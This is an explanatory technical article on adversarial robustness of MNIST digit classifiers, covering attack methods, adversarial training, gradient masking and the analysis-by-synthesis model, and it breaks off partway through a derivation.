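# Human-level robustness on MNIST and other perception tasks: how far machine learning falls short of people

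## What would it mean for a digit classifier to be as robust as a person?

MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers have used it since the mid-1990s to train and compare classifiers, which are programs that take an image and return one label from a fixed list, here the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, layered functions with thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts to fit labelled examples. Good networks make about as few mistakes as people do on ordinary MNIST images, but deliberate changes that a person barely notices can cut a network's accuracy from 99% to almost zero.

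A robust classifier keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that do not matter. People determine which changes matter, since a mark is a particular digit only if people read it that way. A digit classifier is therefore as robust as a person if it keeps giving the right answer under every change that leaves the digit clear to people, and changes its answer when people would.

### Where MNIST came from

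MNIST was created to fix a problem with the data from an earlier digit-reading competition, organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Paid census workers wrote the training digits, and high school students wrote the test digits. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of digit readers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, calls these students "uncooperative". Competitors who had got below 1% error on held-back census digits did much worse on the students' digits. The cause is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

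LeCun and colleagues, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, mixed the two sources so that training and test images would follow the same distribution (the M in MNIST stands for "modified"). They put the digits of 250 student writers in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then added census digits until each set held 60,000 images. They tested on only the first 10,000 test images, and later researchers did the same. The exact processing steps were lost. In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them closely enough to trace each digit to its NIST original and restore the full test set.

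The original images were pure black and white. MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which turned the edges of the strokes grey, and placed it in a field of 28 by 28 with its centre of mass in the middle. A classifier therefore receives each image as a list of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). Most of them are close to 0 or 1.

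In the 1995 comparison, a simple linear classifier misread 8.4% of the test digits, and the best system, a committee of three neural networks, misread 0.7%. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) listed single systems at 0.42% and calculated that a majority vote among four of them would reach 0.35%. *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* (Deng, 2012) gave the record as about 0.27%, or 27 digits in 10,000. Getting below 0.5% is now routine, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and many researchers consider the dataset too easy.

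### The human error rate

Papers often compare these results with a human error rate of 0.2%, or 20 digits in 10,000. The number comes from one sentence in the 1995 comparison, where LeCun and colleagues call it "our estimate of human performance". They do not say how many people read how many digits, or under what conditions.

Keysers listed the figure as "human performance" in his table of results, but warned that nobody had determined it for the whole test set. He credited it to an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Simard, Le Cun and Denker's *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*. That paper cannot contain a measurement on MNIST, because it dates from 1992, before MNIST existed. It reports a small experiment on 2,007 digits taken from US mail envelopes. Two members of the group labelled the digits by hand and got 2.5% wrong. They also disagreed with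 each other on 2.5%. The paper shows human error on the NIST digits as a bar in a chart, which *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites for a rate of more than 1.5%.

So the 0.2% is an undocumented estimate by the people who built the dataset, though it may still be about right. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also says that people recognise essentially all MNIST digits, and the half of the digits written by census workers is clean. But *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* reports that when its researchers tested themselves on EMNIST, a larger and more recent collection of NIST digits, they still made more than 1.5% errors after a few days of practice. The paper adds that EMNIST images look less like handwritten digits than MNIST images do, so this result is limited evidence about human error on MNIST.

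Some errors are unavoidable because the digit is ambiguous. Keysers printed the test digits that leading systems got wrong, and a few cannot be settled from the image alone, such as a digit that could be a 3 or a 5, or a 4 or a 9. An "error" on such an image is only a disagreement with the recorded label, and in at least one case he thought the "wrong" answer was the better reading. The difference between a network's 0.27% error rate and a human rate of 0.2% is seven digits in the whole test set, which is too few to be meaningful when some labels are doubtful and the human rate is a guess. It is fair to say that networks match people on ordinary MNIST images to within about half a percentage point, but nobody has the data for a more precise comparison.

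### How an attacker builds a misleading digit

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker normally starts with an image the model classifies correctly and looks for a small change, called a perturbation, that makes the model misclassify it.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate how its output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be a score for each digit or just the final label. Another black-box method is to build the perturbation on a substitute network that the attacker has full access to, in the hope that it also fools the target network.

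The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. It uses the same calculus as training, turned round. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Suppose that the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε:

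1. Add a small random change to every pixel, none larger than ε.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Work back through the layers to obtain the gradient of the loss, which is 784 numbers, one for each pixel. A positive number means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss; a negative one means that darkening it would.
4. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
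5. Project the result back into the permitted range: where a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, cut the change back to ε, and where its value has left the scale from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest end.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or a set number of rounds has passed, and if the attack has failed, start again from another random change.

With x for the original image, x_t for the altered image after t rounds, y for the correct label and L for the loss, one round is

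x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇L(x_t, y) ) ),

where Π stands for the projection in step 5. Take a background pixel at 0, a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3. If the gradient at that pixel stays positive, and the random start left it at 0, the pixel brightens for 30 rounds to a dark grey of 0.3 and then stops. One such pixel hardly affects the output. The attack works because the attacker moves all 784 at once, each in the direction that does most harm.

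The method needs a gradient that leads toward misleading images. Some defences flatten or hide the gradient, so the attack fails even though such images lie close by. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look more robust than it is. Careful evaluations therefore include black-box attacks that use only the final label and need no gradient.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker can change an image. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Three norms are common. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

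Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, used perturbation budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L0. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the L-infinity budget allows every pixel to change by up to 0.3, while the L0 budget allows any change to at most 12 pixels. The L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes to 1.5, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

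The L-infinity budget lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, a change with an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. This can turn the whole background from black to dark grey and fade the ink. An L2 budget of 1.5 is much tighter if the attacker spreads it evenly, since each pixel can then change by only 1.5 ÷ 28, or about 0.05. The attacker can instead use it to turn two pixels completely from black to white and a third halfway. An L0 budget of 12 covers only 1.5% of the pixels, but each of the twelve can go from one end of the scale to the other.

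| Budget | Most pixels changed (L0) | Greatest length (L2) | Greatest change to one pixel (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| L2, 1.5 | 784 | 1.5 | 1 |
| L0, 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1 |

None of the three budgets includes every change that another allows, so a model that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. The norms also don't measure what people see. In 1992, Simard and colleagues gave the example of a handwritten 9 that is closer, in Euclidean distance, to a certain 4 than to another 9 with a different slant and thickness.

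### Scoring a model under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack tried within a given budget. Evaluators usually try many attacks. In tests by Schott and colleagues, an ordinary convolutional network (a type that looks for small local patterns across the image) classified 99.1% of unaltered digits correctly, but its robust accuracy was 19% under the L0 budget, 8% under L2 and 0% under L-infinity.

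A score of that kind depends on the budget the evaluator chooses. Schott and colleagues found two defended models whose ranking would reverse if the L-infinity budget rose from 0.3 to 0.35. They therefore preferred the median adversarial distance, the perturbation size at which attacks have fooled the model on half of the test inputs. They recorded the smallest successful perturbation for each image, using zero if the model already misclassified the image and infinity if every attack failed, and took the median. For the ordinary network, the median was nine pixels in L0, 1.1 in L2 and 0.08 in L-infinity, which is about 20 steps on a 256-level grey scale.

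Both measures overstate a model's robustness if the attacks are weak. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation of a certain size exists, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a budget changes the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. In 2018, these guarantees were small. Schott and colleagues cite an earlier network with 99% accuracy and an average guarantee of 0.48 in L2, less than a third of their own budget of 1.5. A model's true robustness lies between the level its makers can prove and the level attackers have so far failed to break.

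### When would MNIST count as solved?

Schott and colleagues proposed a standard without a fixed budget. They would consider MNIST solved for adversarial robustness once a model has at least 99% accuracy on ordinary digits and its adversarial examples begin to look to people as if they could belong to either class. To make such a model read a 4 as a 9, an attacker would have to draw something that a person might also take for a 9. They judged that no neural network known in 2018 met this standard, not even the best one produced by adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

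Accuracy is required because a program that answers "3" to every image can't be fooled but is useless. A more realistic example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Some of its adversarial examples look like blends of two digits, almost by design, but it classifies only 96.9% of ordinary digits correctly. A 99% requirement is still below human performance, since it allows 100 errors where the common estimate for people is 20. Schott and colleagues refer here to a possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

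The requirement about meaning is harder to apply. They supported it with pictures of adversarial examples, which readers can judge for themselves, and set no figure for how many people must find an image ambiguous. Researchers can collect such figures. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), they generated images near the boundaries between digits for artificial neural networks and asked people online whether each image was a digit at all. They kept 135,240 answers from 276 participants, or 490 from each person. Each session also included ten real MNIST digits to check attention, and the researchers kept participants who accepted more than 70% of them. A human baseline from such an experiment will include lapses of attention as well as real failures to read.

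The standard also has the same weakness as all attack-based testing, because it relies on the smallest perturbations that attackers have found. A weak attack, which needs large changes to succeed, can make a fragile model's failures look more reasonable than they are.

### Three different claims

"As robust as a person" can refer to worst-case resistance against a deliberate attacker, who searches the permitted changes for the one that does the most damage. A single success counts against the model. Human robustness to such attacks is mostly assumed. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so researchers do not run projected gradient descent on people. Instead, they look at the altered digits, find them legible and assume other people would too. That assumption is hard to dispute for a change of 0.05 per pixel. It needs checking for larger budgets, because a large enough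 change can turn one digit into another, and a model that keeps its original answer is then wrong.

A weaker claim concerns tolerance of distortion, such as noise, blur, a shift of position or a loss of detail. Here nobody chooses the change to suit the model's weaknesses, and the natural measure is average accuracy as the distortion grows. Human data are easy to gather. Clark and Clark (2019), in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, shrank MNIST digits to random widths between 1 and 28 pixels and collected 10,000 labels from people, who could also answer that they did not recognise the number. For a width of x pixels they fitted the curve

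error = 1 / (1 + e^(0.95x − 6.5)).

By this formula, people misread or give up on about 85% of digits at 5 pixels wide, 46% at 7 and 5% at 10, and they make almost no errors at 14 pixels, half the original width. The formula describes the steep middle of the range, but at full size it gives an error rate of practically zero, which no group of readers achieves. The experiment had about 360 labels for each width, too few to measure an error rate as low as 0.2%.

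A model can do well on distortion and very badly against an attacker. Schott and colleagues tested an ordinary network on digits altered by an L2 distance of at most 1.5. Its accuracy was 96% when the changes were random noise and 8% when they were deliberate attacks. Random noise almost never changes an image in the few directions in which the network is weak, whereas an attacker searches for those directions.

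The remaining claim is about reliability on tasks that people find easy, with no attacker and no distortion. People who can read digits seldom misread a clear one, and a system with human-level reliability would make its mistakes on images that people also find doubtful. An error rate doesn't show which images a system gets wrong. The four systems that Keysers compared made between 42 and 63 mistakes each on the 10,000 test digits, but only eight digits were misread by all four. At least one of the other systems could therefore read most of the digits that any one system got wrong, so the mistakes were largely due to the system rather than the handwriting. The same kind of comparison applies to any task that people do without effort, such as counting a few objects in a picture.

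## How robust did adversarial training make digit classifiers?

By 2018 researchers had broken nearly every proposed defence against adversarial examples. According to Schott and colleagues, the one exception was a form of adversarial training that a group at MIT described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The group's network still read about 89% of the test digits correctly when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, while an ordinary network scores close to 0% under the same attack. But the network was much weaker against other kinds of change, and gradient masking hid part of this weakness.

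### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause. Their objective is

min_θ E[ max_(δ in S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images, and x, y and L are the image, label and loss as before. S is the set of permitted changes δ, which in the MNIST experiments means every change of at most 0.3 per pixel. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the trainer could make the worst-case loss on an image small enough, no permitted change to that image would fool the network.

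Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, then run 40 rounds of projected gradient descent against the current weights, with a step of 0.01.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
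4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Step 4 reduces the loss at one altered version of each image, while the objective is to reduce the loss at the worst version. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, a gradient descent step on the weights at that point also lowers the maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because these networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack may stop at a local maximum. The loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

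Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the attack was missing points with much higher loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of several test images and found many separate local maxima, all with similar losses. They conjectured that a network trained this way would resist any attacker who relies on gradients, and they expected attackers without access to the gradient to do even worse.

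Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large enough network. A network trained against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of 0.3, resisted that attack but not projected gradient descent. Very small networks trained against projected gradient descent classified every image as the same digit.

### Results within the training budget

The main network had two convolutional layers and a large final layer. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits but only 6.4% of those altered by a single-step attack. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits. Its accuracy fell with stronger attacks, from 95.6% against the single-step attack to 93.2% against one 40-step run and 89.3% against 100-step runs from 20 random starts per image.

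Mądry and colleagues then invited others to find stronger attacks. According to the project page, *mnist challenge*, they kept one network's weights secret until October 2017, then released them and maintained a public list of the best white-box attacks. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018), Zheng, Chen and Ren beat every attack on that list, using 50 random starts to bring the accuracy down to 88.79%. After more than a year of public attempts, that was only half a percentage point below the figure in the original paper, so the defence performed as its makers had claimed against perturbations within the size limit it was designed for.

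Within its training budget of 0.3, the network still fell short of human performance, assuming that people can read digits altered this much. Such changes fade the ink but leave it clearly brighter than the background. The network's accuracy also dropped sharply just above the budget. Schott and colleagues found a median adversarial distance of 0.34, at which black pixels still can't rise above 0.34 or white ones fall below 0.66. Little changes for a reader between 0.3 and 0.34. Everyone must fail at 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues noted, because the attacker can then turn the whole image the same grey.

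### Changes measured in other norms

The network did much worse when Schott and colleagues measured changes in other norms. The median L2 distance needed to fool it was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for an undefended network. With an L2 budget of 1.5, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 8% for the undefended network. In L0, it did worse than the undefended network. Changing four pixels fooled it on half of the images, while fooling the undefended network on half took nine. With a budget of twelve pixels, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 19% for the undefended network.

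In their 2018 preprint, Schott and colleagues described this as overfitting to the L-infinity norm. In the published abstract, they instead called the network less robust than undefended networks to L0 perturbations and still highly susceptible to L2 perturbations. The new wording fits the numbers better, since the L2 results did improve somewhat. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also considered the word "overfitting" somewhat unfair, because the network resisted the attacks it was trained to resist.

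Human-level robustness is a broader requirement, since people do not depend on a limit of 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already shown that this limit is a poor match for what people see. Their attack kept the total change small but let single pixels change a lot. The resulting adversarial examples exceeded the challenge's limit of 0.3 but looked hardly distorted.

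### Rounding pixels to black or white

Schott and colleagues also argued that a trivial defence does nearly as well as adversarial training. They rounded each input pixel to an ordinary convolutional network to 0 if its value was below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, this network had a robust accuracy of 64%, compared with 0% without rounding and 88% for the adversarially trained network. The median adversarial distance was 0.34 for both defences.

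Rounding works because most MNIST pixels are almost black or white. A change of 0.3 takes a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, and a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. Only a pixel that starts between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the 0.5 threshold. Those grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of the strokes, so the attacker can thicken or thin a line slightly but can't put a mark on an empty background.

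Under an L2 budget, the attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few pixels. Raising a black pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum of squares. A budget of 1.5 allows a sum of 1.5² = 2.25, so the attacker can raise 2.25 ÷ 0.25 = 9 black pixels to the threshold, and rounding then turns all nine pure white. Without rounding, the same budget would turn only two pixels completely white. Rounding magnifies these changes, which probably explains why the rounding network had a median L2 distance of 0.9, below even the undefended network's 1.1.

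Adversarial training and rounding have equal medians, but adversarial training scores 24 percentage points higher at a budget of 0.3. The rounding result mainly shows that a high L-infinity score on MNIST is weak evidence that a network reads digits as people do, because a network can get most of the way to such a score with a rule unrelated to the shapes of digits.

### Confident answers on unrecognisable images

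A person shown random specks can say that there is no digit. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient to raise a network's probability for a chosen digit above 90%. This worked on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, and the resulting images did not look like digits.

Adversarial training does little to prevent confident errors on random noise, because every altered training image lies within 0.3 of a real digit and noise lies far outside that range. A standard classifier also has to divide all of its probability among the ten digits, leaving none for "not a digit". Schott and colleagues' own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), judges an image by how well it fits a model of each digit, and its final step spreads the probability evenly when no digit fits. Adding that step to ordinary networks did not help. The researchers printed sample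 images but gave no success rate, so the experiment shows that these errors exist but not how common they are.

The adversarially trained network also failed the requirement that adversarial changes make sense to people. The changes in its L2 adversarial examples were clearly visible, unlike those for the undefended network. But when a change switched the network's answer from one digit to another, the image did not usually look like something between the two.

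### How one attack gave the wrong answer

The L2 result of 1.4 contradicted the original paper, in which Mądry and colleagues reported that their network kept "quite good accuracy" against L2 attacks even at a distance of 4.5. Schott and colleagues read a median distance above 5 from that paper's graph. Mądry and colleagues judged changes at a distance of 4 large enough to make people misread the digits too. If their attacks had found the smallest changes that fool the network, it would have been close to human-level robustness in this norm.

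But they had used only projected gradient descent. The much smaller distance came from the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed for attackers who can see nothing but the final label. It works backwards from a large change:

1. Start from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random pixel values.
2. Take a small step in a random direction that leaves the distance to the original image the same.
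3. If the network still misclassifies the result, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the network still gets it wrong. Otherwise go back and try another direction.
5. Adjust the step sizes so that about half of the random steps succeed, and stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

The Boundary Attack is slow. On a network for photographs, Brendel and colleagues needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while a strong gradient attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes through the network. But the Boundary Attack still works when a defence hides the gradient. They showed this on defensive distillation, an earlier defence that had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Distillation made the network's output probabilities so extreme that the gradient almost vanished. On MNIST, the Boundary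 Attack needed changes only about 8% larger to fool the distilled network than to fool the undefended one.

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each network. These are some of the median L2 distances they found:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Final label | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradient | 1.1 | 4.8 |
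| DeepFool | Gradient | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Boundary Attack | Final label | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Smallest change from any attack | | 1.1 | 1.4 |

On the undefended network, the gradient attacks and the Boundary Attack give roughly the same estimate of L2 robustness. On the adversarially trained network, projected gradient descent is hardly better than random noise, and DeepFool, which treats the network as approximately linear, is worse. An evaluator who ran only those two attacks would conclude that the defence had made the network at least four times as robust in L2 distance.

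The Boundary Attack isn't always the strongest attack. Against the rounding network, it found adversarial examples at a median distance of 3.3, while DeepFool, which is gradient-based, found them at 1.0. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Schott and colleagues had the gradient-based attacks ignore that step when computing gradients.

### Why the gradient disappeared

Mądry and colleagues had found most of the explanation for their network's robustness in its first layer. The layer had 32 filters, which normally respond to small patterns such as edges. After adversarial training only three were active, and each responded to a single pixel, and only when its value was above a threshold. The network had learned a softer version of rounding. These filters could not have been the whole defence, though, because when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial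 training, a simple gradient attack fooled it on every test image.

Tramèr and Boneh worked out how the filters mask the gradient. Each has the form

output = max(0, α(x − t)),

where x is the value of a pixel, α is a positive number and the threshold t is 0.3 or 0.7. One filter in the network from the public challenge had α = 1.34 and t = 0.3. Its output is 0 for any pixel up to 0.3, and then rises to 1.34 × 0.7 = 0.94 for a white pixel.

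Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the filter gives real protection against changes to black background pixels, because no allowed change can push them past the threshold. Other filters with very small weights still respond, which leaves a weak but smooth gradient for the attack to follow.

Under an L2 budget, the attacker could change the filter's output a great deal by turning two black pixels white. But the filter's output is flat at a black pixel, so the gradient is zero and can't guide projected gradient descent to which of the hundreds of black pixels to brighten. The method instead spreads the budget where it does little harm. The flat region doesn't affect the Boundary Attack in this way, because that attack starts from an image in which many pixels are already past the threshold and tests actual changes.

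Tramèr and Boneh trained their own copy of the network and measured the effect with an L2 budget of 2. The copy's accuracy was 78.1% under projected gradient descent but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. A second network, which they trained directly against L2 attacks, scored 74.7% under projected gradient descent and 71.8% under the best combination of attacks. Testing with projected gradient descent alone would have wrongly ranked the first network as more robust.

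### Training against three norms at once

One remedy is to train against several kinds of change together. Tramèr and Boneh tried this with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, so a budget of 10 lets the attacker turn ten pixels completely from black to white. For each training image they ran one gradient attack per norm and trained on whichever altered image had the highest loss. They then tested each network on 1,000 digits with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly. In the last column, the attacker may choose the most damaging norm for each digit.

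| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The network trained against all three norms was the most robust overall, but it got only 52% of the digits right against the full set of attacks. If one network could do as well against each norm as the network trained against that norm alone, it might reach 71.8%, the lowest of those three scores.

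Gradient masking was part of the cause. No single gradient attack brought the network's accuracy below 70%, but the Boundary Attack brought it to 59.7% in L2 alone. The network had again learned threshold filters, which resist L-infinity changes and hide the gradient in the other two norms. The training objective is a low loss at the worst permitted change, but the procedure measures the loss only at the change that a gradient attack finds. This encourages masking, because a network can lower the measured loss by making the attack fail instead of becoming more robust. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports masked gradients in MNIST networks trained this way.

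Tramèr and Boneh also suspected a deeper conflict between robustness to different types of attack, and proved that one exists in a simple artificial task. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An L-infinity attacker can shift all the weak features enough to reverse their correlation with the label but can't reverse the strong feature, while an L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature but can't shift all the weak ones that far.

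Suppose the strong feature now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The example may be a +1 that an L-infinity attacker has altered or a −1 that an L1 attacker has altered. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both cases, so an answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Its accuracies against the two attackers can therefore average at most 50%, which is no better than guessing.

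Tramèr and Boneh warned that real images are far more complicated than this task. If people can read digits altered within any of the three budgets, as researchers generally assume, then the conflict isn't inherent to handwritten digits, and the networks are relying on the wrong features. Some researchers had dismissed MNIST as a test of defences because rounding and similar tricks work so well in L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that MNIST was a worthwhile test, because those tricks became a handicap once the attacker could choose the norm.

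They also rotated digits by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, changes that pixel norms describe badly. When they chose the worst rotation and shift for each digit, the accuracy of the network trained against L-infinity changes fell to 0.2%. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to 83.8% against an attacker who could use either kind. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine them at reduced strength, for example half the rotation and shift with half the pixel change.

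## Does a classifier that models how digits look do better?

An adversarially trained network can use any feature that separates the digits, and on MNIST it learned to apply thresholds to single pixels. Schott and colleagues built a classifier, ABS, that has to account for the whole image. It has ten generative models, each of which can draw new examples of one digit. To classify an image, ABS finds the best-fitting drawing from each model, then chooses the digit whose drawing fits best. ABS was much more robust than the adversarially trained network when attackers changed a few pixels or kept the L2 distance small, but it failed on most images when they could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

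The idea came from neuroscience. The human visual cortex has many feedback connections, whose exact function is unclear. In *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis*, an earlier version of the same paper, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) suggested that feedback may check the brain's first guess. If a slightly altered picture of a cat leads to the guess "bus", the brain could compare the picture with what a bus should look like and find no match.

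Several earlier defences had also used generative models, but only to clean up an image before an ordinary network classified it. None proved effective. Schott and colleagues pointed out that the ordinary network was still as easy to fool as before, so they left it out and used the generative models alone to classify images.

### From Bayes' rule to a score for each digit

An ordinary network calculates p(y | x), the probability of each digit y given the image x, directly. ABS instead learns p(x | y), which describes how likely the image is if the digit is y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

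p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

The ten digits are about equally common, so p(y) is close to a tenth for each, and p(x) is the same for all of them. The ranking of the digits therefore depends almost entirely on the likelihood, p(x | y). Classifiers of this type had a reputation for low accuracy, and Schott and colleagues aimed to reach at least 99%.

ABS estimates the likelihood with variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. In ABS, the latent vector z has eight numbers. Each digit has its own autoencoder, trained only on images of that digit, so the decoder for 4 learns to draw only 4s, in different styles.

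The likelihood of an image under one of these models is an average over every possible latent vector:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

Here p(z) is a standard normal distribution, which makes vectors near zero common and distant ones rare. The integral is too hard to compute, so the training procedure works with a lower bound instead. If q(z | x) is the distribution of latent vectors that the encoder proposes for the image, multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

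log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) ],

where E_q is an average over the encoder's proposals. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It follows that

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from the proposed vectors. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the distribution of these vectors differs from the standard normal distribution, so it penalises images that need an unusual latent vector. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound. Schott and colleagues started the penalty at ten times its normal weight and reduced it to normal over 50 passes through the data.

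### Searching for the best drawing

The encoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could fool it. Schott and colleagues used it only in training and replaced it with a search when classifying:

1. For each digit, try 8,000 random latent vectors and score the drawing that the decoder makes from each.
2. Take the best of them and improve it with 50 steps of gradient descent, which adjust the latent vector and leave the image alone.
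3. Keep the highest score as that digit's score.
4. Compare the ten scores.

The score for digit y is

ℓ_y(x) = max_z [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − KL(z) ] + C,

where G_y(z) is the drawing that y's decoder makes from z, and ‖G_y(z) − x‖ is its Euclidean distance from the image. The fixed number σ sets how heavily a mismatch counts, KL(z) is the penalty for an unusual latent vector, and C is a constant. The attacker's pixels never pass through a network. They affect the score only through their distance from the drawings.

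### How η makes the model unsure

A blank wall fits every digit badly, but it will still fit one of them slightly less badly than the rest. The standard way of turning scores into probabilities considers only their relative size, so it can produce a confident answer in such a case. ABS adds a small constant η (eta) to every digit's likelihood:

p(y | x) = ( e^(α·ℓ_y(x)) + η ) / Σ_c ( e^(α·ℓ_c(x)) + η ),

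where α is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all the digits c. Suppose that there are only two digits, 3 and 8, and that η is 0.01. The likelihoods in this example are invented, and they stand for the scaled values e^(α·ℓ).

| Image | Likelihood as a 3 | Likelihood as an 8 | Probability of 3 without η | Probability of 3 with η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 3 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 95.0% |
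| Random specks | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 99.0% | 50.2% |

The specks are a hundred times more likely as a 3 than as an 8, so without η the probability of a 3 is 99%. With η, it is 0.0101 / (0.0101 + 0.010001), or about 50%. For the clear 3, the likelihood is much larger than η, so adding η makes little difference.

Schott and colleagues added a constant, η, to every digit's likelihood. They set it to 0.000039, which gave ABS a median confidence of 90% on test digits. If the likelihoods of the nine wrong digits are close to zero, a confidence of 90% means that the winning likelihood is 80 times η. If the winning likelihood equaled η, the confidence would be only 2/11, or 18%. Adding the same constant to every likelihood doesn't change their order, so η has no effect on accuracy or on the size of the change needed to fool the model.

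In the test that started from random noise, ABS did not give high-confidence answers to unrecognisable images. The same constant had not helped ordinary networks, probably because their scores do not measure how well an image matches a digit. Noise can get a very high score for a digit from an ordinary network, but it is far from every drawing that a decoder can make.

### Why the score can change only gradually

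In an ordinary network, a small change to the input can grow from layer to layer. In ABS, the score depends on distances, and moving the image by an L2 length of ε changes its distance from any fixed drawing by at most ε. Schott and colleagues used this limit to work out how far an attacker must move an image before the answer can change.

Let r be the distance from the original image to the best drawing of the correct digit y. After the attack, that drawing is at most r + ε away, so the correct digit's score is at least

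ℓ_y(x) − (2rε + ε²) / (2σ²).

The search may find a better drawing for the altered image, but that would only raise the score. Now let d be the distance from the original image to the closest drawing that the decoder for some wrong digit can make. After the attack, every drawing of the wrong digit is still at least d − ε away. As long as ε is no larger than d, the wrong digit's score is at most

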